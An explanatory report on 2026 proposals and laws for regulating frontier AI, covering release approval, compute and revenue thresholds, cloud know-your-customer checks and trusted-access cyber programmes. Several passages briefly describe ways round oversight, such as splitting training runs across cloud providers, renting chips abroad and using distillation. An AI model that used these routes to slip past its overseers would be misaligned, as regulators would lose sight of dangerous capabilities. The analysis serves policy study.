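On 29 September Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises. The companies promised internal controls, risk reviews and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and gives no one the power to refuse a release.

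### Who could block a release

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a binding rule, which he presented as a step beyond Trump's order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had not asked for one before because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety procedures and incidents. He thought disclosure was no longer enough once Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer security.

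His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Whether the evaluator should be an agency or a licensed private firm is a separate question. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's accompanying framework, would have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's own tests and risk reports.

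If a regulator does nothing, a model that needs approval stays off the market, while a model that the regulator only has the power to block can be released once the required tests are complete. This difference matters a great deal to a small company. A slow or understaffed office harms developers much less under Amodei's power to block than under drug-style approval, but it also protects the public less.

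On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains what each would involve. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. That would close the main gap in model approval, which leaves the developer free to use a dangerous model itself. An agency would set capability levels that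 no model could pass without matching progress in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier model, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt. The rule mainly addresses loss of control. It addresses misuse by outsiders only indirectly, by leaving more time to prepare safeguards.

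Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, but also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) lists two principles: the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though its chief scientist has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the companies would agree the standards among themselves, and that the essay names nobody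 to check them and no penalty. A newcomer would find it harder to influence a standard that the leaders set for one another than a law that a legislature debates in public.

Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that in October no comprehensive federal law governed the development of AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and halt other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The same article discusses a draft bill from October that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, who said the draft would have overridden some state laws and let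 the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm.

| Text | Who could say no | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's June proposal | The government, after outside tests | Release |
| October draft bill, as Bullock describes it | The government | Models that threaten imminent catastrophic harm |
| Amodei's November proposal | Regulators | Release, training or internal use |
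| OpenAI's November proposal | Not specified | Progress past a threshold without safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a general ban | Superintelligent AI for good, other advanced development for a time |

Several critics doubt that the power to block releases would do much good. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports tests and audits but notes that the major companies already test their models, and doubts that the tests constrain them. He also accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows.

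If these critics are right, licensing would make newcomers pay for tests that prevent little misuse. But a test that misses some dangers can still catch others, and checking whether a model can break into a given system is easier than predicting everything it might do. The case for letting officials block a release is strongest where the test resembles the harm, as it does with cyberattacks, and weakest where officials must guess how a model will behave.

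*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. An authority that can halt one company's training while its rivals carry on can decide who leads the industry. Amodei's June essay did ask for protection against favouritism, but only in a single clause.

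### What drug and aircraft approval suggest

Amodei cites drugs and aircraft as precedents, but the same essay shows why a start-up might fear a similar approval process. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe, and he worries that AI-designed drugs will overload the system. Few AI developers could survive a delay even a tenth as long.

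The figure overstates how long approval of AI would take. Most of those years go into clinical trials, which have to follow patients over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to judge a finished application in about ten months, or six for drugs that get priority. Testing a model's ability to write attack code doesn't involve patients and may take only weeks. But a ten-month review could still use up most of a model's commercial life, since a model may be out of date in a year, while a drug stays useful for decades.

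The entrenchment argument depends on small applicants waiting longer than large ones, and the typical time does not show whether they do. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a new-drug application with clinical data, and it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A waiver reduces K but does not shorten the wait.

Large applicants have a subtler advantage in aviation. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on its behalf, which suits a company with a large, experienced engineering staff. The FAA relied on this arrangement at Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator short of experts would be under the same pressure to delegate work to the leading developers, which employ most of the experts.

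### Who can pay for a 90-day wait

Suppose a start-up and an established company have each just finished a $1 billion model, and each spends $40 million a month on wages and rented hardware. If a law makes both wait 90 days for approval, each spends $120 million during the wait. The established company's older products bring in $500 million a month, so about a week's income covers the bill. The start-up has $100 million left and runs out of money after 75 days. It could borrow, but the lender would have to commit before knowing whether the authority would approve the model. It could also seek money from a large company, as OpenAI did with Microsoft. A 30-day wait would cost $40 million, which the start-up could cover.

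The established company may even gain. If the start-up's model would have taken $50 million a month in sales from the established company's older products, a three-month wait lets the company keep $150 million, more than the $120 million it spends while its own new model waits. This is a case of raising rivals' costs through a rule that applies equally to everyone. The gain is smaller if the company's own new model would have brought in many new customers.

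A wait that applies to every developer reduces V less than the six-month delay in the earlier example, where the better model still arrived on schedule. If every rival has to wait just as long, the better model is late too, and the developer gets its full period of sales. The initial wait remains a problem for the start-up, which has to pay for it before any sales begin.

### Whether an equal wait keeps the leader ahead

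Suppose a leading developer finishes its model on day 0, its nearest rival finishes on day 120, and approval before release takes 90 days. If both must wait for approval, the leader releases on day 90 and the rival on day 210, so the lead is still 120 days. If only the leader must wait, the rival releases on day 120 and the lead falls to 30 days.

Amodei estimates that the American frontier companies are usually a few months apart, and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait that applied only in the United States could use up half of a six-month lead over China. An American company that waited alone would lose most of its lead over the others. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei calls "very substantial" at the current pace. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, contrasts this delay with Google's release of four frontier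 models since mid-October. OpenAI similarly complains that it paused work on its strongest models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. These are the best arguments for a law over voluntary restraint, and Amodei made the same point in September when he called for rules covering all American frontier companies.

The proposed 60 to 90 day wait before a new model may help to build the next one works differently. It does not itself stop the company from selling the new model, so it costs a start-up little cash. What it slows is research, and it slows the leader most. Let W be the months of work that the next model would take with the old model's help, and let s be how many times faster the work goes with the new one. Without a wait, the next model takes W ÷ s months. With a wait of w months, the company works at the old speed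 for w months and at the new speed afterwards, so the next model takes

w + (W − w) ÷ s

The wait therefore adds w × (1 − 1/s) months. Suppose that W is 6, w is 3, and the leader works twice as fast with its new model. The leader then needs 4.5 months instead of 3. A rival that works only 1.5 times as fast with its new model needs 5 months instead of 4. The rule cuts the leader's gain on the rival in each generation from one month to half a month.

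Doubling is a plausible assumption. Diario TI cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because it used its own AI. The claim comes from METR, an independent evaluator, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

However fast the new model makes the work, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year. But a company that now needs six months per generation could still double its pace. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes this complaint, calling the proposed waits "too fast" and saying that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which would add about a week in the same example.

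The agency's power to extend the wait affects competition more than the standard period does. Extending the wait for every company would leave their relative positions unchanged, but an extra 90 days for one company could let a competitor overtake it. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons and let the company appeal, which would make a hostile extension harder to justify.

Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies. A smaller developer could then buy access to a leader's new model and, unless the seller's terms of use forbade it, immediately use the model for its own research while the leader waited. That would help smaller companies catch up and let them advance without the tests and evaluators the law requires of the leader.

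## Compute and revenue thresholds: who is covered

Amodei's law would bind only frontier companies, so it needs a test to identify them. Most existing laws on frontier AI use a threshold based on the amount of computation a developer used in training, and some also consider the company's revenue. The threshold determines which firms bear the costs and which dangerous models escape the rules, and both groups change from year to year even when the law stays the same.

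### Why lawmakers count computation

Legislators worry about what a model can do, but developers often discover this only after training or even releasing it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this is too late, because the model may already be causing harm or someone may have stolen a copy. A developer has to plan its computation and secure the chips in advance, so it can notify the authorities before training starts.

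Few firms train on this scale. In September 2024, Belfield argued that governments could focus on 5 to 10 companies, and that the few able to train frontier models did so only once or twice a year. He expected compliance to cost them a small fraction of their development spending, while developers below the threshold would avoid that burden. He assumed that progress would continue to depend mainly on more computation, and conceded that large improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken his case.

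Compute thresholds treat computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The first link rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation and data perform better, and it holds best between models of the same age built by similar methods. The link between capability and risk is looser. A very capable model with good safeguards may be safer than a small specialised one, such as the drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxic molecules on a laptop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but considers it useful because it is fairly easy to measure. The paper proposes using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability to decide which of them need more safeguards.

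### The lines in the law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still use the 10²⁶ threshold as their reference point.

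| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP, as a guideline | None | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | The duties above, plus model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Since 2 August 2025 |
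| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All: a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large firms: a public safety framework and risk summaries | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large firms also disclose their owners and pay for the regulator | Signed December 2025, amended 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
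| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large firms | Signed July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 |

A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Both procedures are set out in an article reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A small developer whose model stays below the threshold can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, of avoiding the heavier duties.

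The Commission set the EU's lower threshold at 10²³ FLOP in guidelines issued in July 2025. A working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the tenfold increase spares some of the smallest developers. The threshold can still cover start-ups. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros, so a 10²³ run should cost a few hundred thousand, which a start-up can easily afford. A start-up above the threshold has light duties, but it still has to find someone to carry them out.

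New York's current definitions come from amendments to its original law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version but complained that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments bring the law into line with California's. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

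CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, but the statute has two tiers, as the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) makes clear. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. (CSIS also dates the start of the law to January 2027, which is in fact when the first yearly reviews are due.)

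The revenue threshold was originally $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, and also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

Illinois kept the audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

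New York and Illinois also charge large developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the scheme. If that means equal shares, six firms would each pay $2 million a year towards an office that costs $12 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a firm just above the $500 million line and 0.004 per cent for a firm with revenue of $50 billion. Both charges are small, and each firm would pay less as more firms crossed the line.

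The three state laws do little about abuse by those in control of AI. Each excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks developers must manage. The summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant, since a company's staff can use a model long before any customer does, but all three states keep them out of public records. The EU's code of practice goes further and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks to assess.

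### How many models are above the line

In February 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). By May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above that level (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the European threshold of 10²⁵ covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10²⁶.

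The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute and none of the three models counted above 10²⁶ FLOP was among the strongest of 2026. Bornstein and Bedi estimated that the most advanced models were trained with close to 10²⁷ FLOP. If an organisation that specialises in such estimates cannot tell which models are above the threshold, a small competitor or a journalist has little chance of showing that a company failed to report as required. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider how easily outsiders could verify them.

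### A fixed line fails in two directions

Imagine that a model able to give real help with making a pathogen takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

With g = 3, the model needs 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. A month or so later it drops below the European line of 10²⁵. With g = 6, it takes only about 15 months to get there. In general, a capability that now needs C reaches a lower line L after

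log(C ÷ L) ÷ log g years

The compute needed to reach the dangerous capability starts at the American threshold and falls below it almost at once. The state laws therefore cover the first company to reach that capability, but may not cover a company that matches it a year later.

The rates of 3 and 6 are assumptions, but Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 give a lower bound. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of the compute 33 months later, which is a rate of about 1.8 a year, and the true rate was higher because the later model was also more capable. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, but it shows that the problem has already arrived in Europe. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold for systemic risk, while the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2, at about 4 × 10²⁴, is below it.

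As budgets grow, more models cross the same threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and divides the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It projects, with 90 per cent confidence, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The projected number grows faster each year. According to the paper, its central estimates are probably too low, because the database behind them includes only notable models. About eighteen models above 10²⁵, the European threshold, were known in May 2026, so reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would take nearly three new ones a month.

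The forecast counts models rather than firms, and one company may train dozens of them. A hundred models from eight companies would mean more work for regulators but no new burden on small developers. But as prices fall, some smaller companies will probably cross the threshold too. If a training run at the European threshold cost €50 million in 2024 and the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about €17 million in 2027. A rule written for a few very large companies would then also cover medium-sized ones, even if no one had amended it.

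The European threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model and, in the same year, cover a harmless newcomer. Raising it would help newcomers but let more dangerous models through, and lowering it would do the opposite. The state laws avoid part of this problem by reserving their heavier duties for companies with large revenues, but those duties then don't apply to dangerous models from small companies.

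### Computation that the count misses

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the computer scientist Sara Hooker questions training compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The decay described above supports her warning. Another difficulty is that computation outside training can also make a model more capable.

A user can let a model work longer on a question, or run it many times and keep the best attempt, and none of that computation enters the training total. Suppose that a small model writes a working attack in 1 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

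1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Using extra computation to generate many attempts helps only if the user can easily tell which ones succeed. Someone attacking software can run the code against a copy of the target, but someone with 300 different recipes for a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory. Extra computation at the point of use is therefore a greater worry for cybersecurity than for biology, and a limit on training computation misses more of the danger from cyberattacks.

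One response is a threshold on the possession of computing hardware, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from a threshold on training. It would cover machines that run models as well as those that train them, and Biden's order required reports on large data centres. A small developer that rents its chips would have no direct obligations, although the cloud company might pass on the cost of complying.

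California's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (further training on scored attempts). A start-up does not become a frontier developer in California or New York just by adapting another company's open-weight model, because the start-up itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's shorter definition is less clear on this point, which matters to small firms that build on the largest open models.

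In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one and acquires some of its ability at much lower cost. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation, probably because of concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. The final version dropped the provision. CSIS thinks this was sensible, because a rule that names one technique may not cover later ones. But dropping it also leaves a way to get dangerous abilities without crossing the law's threshold.

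### Moving the line

Almost everyone agrees that thresholds have to change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls them "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. California gave its officials less freedom. A draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but the final text has the Department of Technology send the legislature recommendations each year. Because legislators decide, it is harder for an official to use the threshold against a particular company, but the threshold will probably lag behind the technology.

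A formula that updates the threshold automatically would avoid the delay. A law could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold each year, the threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. The number of firms near the frontier stays small, and newcomers can train much larger models each year before the law applies to them. This arrangement suits small developers best.

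Over the same two years, however, the compute needed to train a model that helps with a pathogen has fallen from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, at the slower rate of decay. That requirement was equal to the threshold at the start and is now less than 1/140 of it.

The danger of that gap depends on what defenders have done in the meantime. If software owners have spent the two years fixing flaws, a model that finds them may pose much less of a threat, and the threshold can safely rise. No comparable repair exists for a pathogen without a vaccine or treatment. To keep covering models that could help someone make one, the threshold would have to fall as quickly as the training requirement, to 10²⁵ after about two years and 10²⁴ after about four. It would then cover a growing number of small laboratories and companies, most of whose models would be harmless. A compute threshold can delay the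 spread of an offence-dominant capability, but it can't contain one indefinitely without becoming a broad burden on the industry.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The states' revenue test is already a rule about companies. A Michigan bill, which has little momentum so far, would test spending instead. According to CSIS, it would apply to models that cost more than $5 million in computation, if the developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. DeepSeek supposedly spent only about $6 million on that model, but the experiments that led to it seem to have cost much more, and a yearly total would include them.

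Many of the duties concern the company in any case. Security, a safety framework, an audit and the disclosure of owners don't have to be repeated for each model. A company test also can't decay in the way a compute test does. A large developer that learns to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation remains large, and it cannot escape by dividing its work among several medium-sized models. (The state laws do not get this benefit in full, because they require a company to pass the compute test as well.)

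A company test exempts small developers almost completely, so it does less to entrench the leaders than any other kind of threshold. But small companies may also produce dangerous models. Newsom gave this reason when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train, and he thought that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The legislature accepted this risk in SB 53 to avoid burdening small firms, but the law includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

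Revenue is also a poor measure of resources in AI. A laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no products on sale has no revenue, so under the state laws it would face only the lighter duties, however capable its models were. A retailer with billions in sales would count as a large developer as soon as it developed a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending on computation, which the Michigan bill uses, is a more direct measure of what a company can build.

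Any threshold based on the size of the company makes a developer's costs jump when it crosses the line. Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year and a developer's revenue is about to grow from $490 million to $510 million, which takes it over the threshold. At a profit margin of 30 per cent, the growth adds $6 million in profit, less than the new duties cost. The owners could therefore gain by staying below the threshold, or by selling the business to a company that already has a framework and an auditor and would pay little extra. This incentive is weak, because $10 million is only about 2 per cent of revenue and a successful AI company may double its sales in a year. Phasing in the duties over a range of revenue would weaken it further.

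### Testing for the capability itself

Capability tests measure how dangerous a model is more directly than training compute or developer revenue do. But if a law covered only models with a given dangerous capability, developers would not know whether it applied to them until they had trained and tested their models. If 1,000 developers each spent $200,000 on tests, they would spend $200 million in total, mostly to learn that their models were harmless. A leading company could easily afford $200,000, but the same amount would add 4 per cent to the cost of a $5 million project.

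The state laws avoid this by combining the tests. Compute and revenue determine which companies have to act, and those companies then set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Small developers don't have to test anything. The arrangement also lets the largest companies decide what counts as dangerous, though in Illinois an auditor will check whether they follow their own rules.

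Public bodies could do the testing instead. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI both examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. No state law had required that developer to report. The EU could use findings like these, through its power of designation, to place a small developer under the heavier duties without imposing them on all similar developers. CSIS suggests that Michigan adopt a similar power in place of its $5 million threshold.

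A power for the authority to single out small developers would cost most of them nothing. The few it chose would have to run evaluations, report incidents and strengthen their security without having budgeted for it, and investors would have to allow for that possibility. If a developer had already published its model's weights, the decision would also come too late to stop anyone from using the model.

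## Identity checks on cloud customers and users of powerful models

Compute thresholds rely on developers to count and report their own computation. Most developers rent their chips, though, and the companies that own the chips know from billing how much each customer uses. A know-your-customer rule for cloud companies would use that information. In 2026 the leading AI companies also began vetting people who wanted the full abilities of their strongest models, an arrangement known as trusted access. The two kinds of checks stop different people and burden different firms.

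### Five steps for a cloud company

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own supply. Renting also leaves more control than selling, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment but nobody can recall an exported one.

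The checks they proposed for large customers come down to five steps:

1. Identify the customer. The provider records the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, who are the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent of it.
2. Verify those details against government registries, and ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it.
3. Detect a large training run by adding up the chip-hours each customer uses and converting them into FLOP.
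4. Report customers who fit a high-risk profile that the government has defined. Warning signs include strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more computation than the best current models need.
5. Refuse organisations on the government's export blacklist unless they have a licence, and keep a record of the decision.

Identifying customers is fairly easy, because they have already given the same details to their banks. Confirming what they use the computing for is harder, because providers often cannot see what runs on their machines, and some sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible to look.

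Detection is mostly arithmetic. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 10,000 of them would reach the American states' threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Chips rarely run at full speed, so a total worked out this way is too high. The same chips could also spend those 116 days answering the public's questions, and the chip-hours would be the same. Egan and Heim therefore suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, which tend to differ between training a model and running it. The provider knows both from the order and does not need to see the customer's code or data.

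They would have set the first threshold at about the computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have faced the checks.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, which would have required every American cloud provider to verify the identity of its foreign customers and to make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have exempted providers with a good programme against abuse, but the identity checks had no minimum amount of computation, so they would have applied even to a small provider with a single foreign customer.

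The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the reports on AI training. Congress then approached the subject through export controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's export office had not counted cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years. The Remote Access Security Act would let the office require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a Senate version had sponsors from both parties.

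The gap was still open that June, when two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This voluntary reporting would cover one of the five steps.

### Ways round a cloud check

A customer can avoid American identity checks by going to a provider outside American jurisdiction. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips it could not legally buy by renting servers in Indonesia. The contract was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. An identity check at Amazon or Microsoft would not have affected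 that deal. An export rule that covers remote access might affect such a deal if the chips are American and the operator wants to buy more of them.

A customer can also stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run among cloud providers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some of their customers responded by breaking up deposits, a practice called structuring. Similarly, a developer could train a model at one provider until the run neared the threshold, then copy the partly trained model to the next. Ten providers could each supply only 10²⁵ FLOP of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They could catch this by comparing customers, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

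Exempting small cloud providers from identity checks would do little to weaken oversight of large training runs. By the arithmetic above, a provider with 2,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Egan and Heim would apply the scheme only to providers with enough hardware to pass the threshold.

The largest gap is attackers who do not train models. A criminal attacking a hospital's network can download an open-weight model and run it on a few rented chips, far below any threshold. Egan and Heim exclude computation used to run models from their scheme. They also concede that some less advanced models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but argue that a threshold low enough to catch those models would collect too much information to be useful. So the cloud check works mainly against a company or state-backed laboratory that hopes to train a frontier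 model on American hardware without the US government noticing. That is a real concern, but most outsiders who might misuse AI would never face the check.

### Trusted access at three companies

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. Fable, which anyone can buy, has safeguards that block or limit help with cybersecurity and biology. Mythos, which is for vetted users, lacks some of those safeguards. Outside those fields, the restriction has little effect on customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific computing tasks. The restriction affects security firms far more, because the safeguards block the kind of work they sell.

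In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and let open-source maintainers apply through a separate programme. By June about 200 firms had access, according to Fortune (2026). A government order on foreign nationals interrupted the programme that month, and Anthropic later widened access to Mythos alongside US government partners, SecurityWeek reported.

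On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only weaker models, and began taking applications at three levels. By late November vetted life scientists could also apply for Mythos. By then the price had fallen from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for the first version to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's programme began in February, and in April the company planned to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. When they opened, Blue provided the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, while Red provided specialised models for riskier research, such as writing working attacks, according to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to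 Frontier AI*.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon, without its cyber guardrails, to its internal teams and selected members of its Fairwind Program. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that other customers, starting with paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers, would get the model once Google had strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and the help pages from OpenAI set out the terms.

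| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations for defensive work, organisations only for simulated attacks | Individuals, organisations, and security vendors through a partner programme | "High-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies |
| What they must show | Photo identity or business registration, plus proof of expertise for simulated attacks | Identity and authorised security work | A clean security history and record of ethical conduct |
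| Who decides | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
| Serving their own customers | Needs a separate approval for each service or product | Only through the partner programme | May not share or resell the model |

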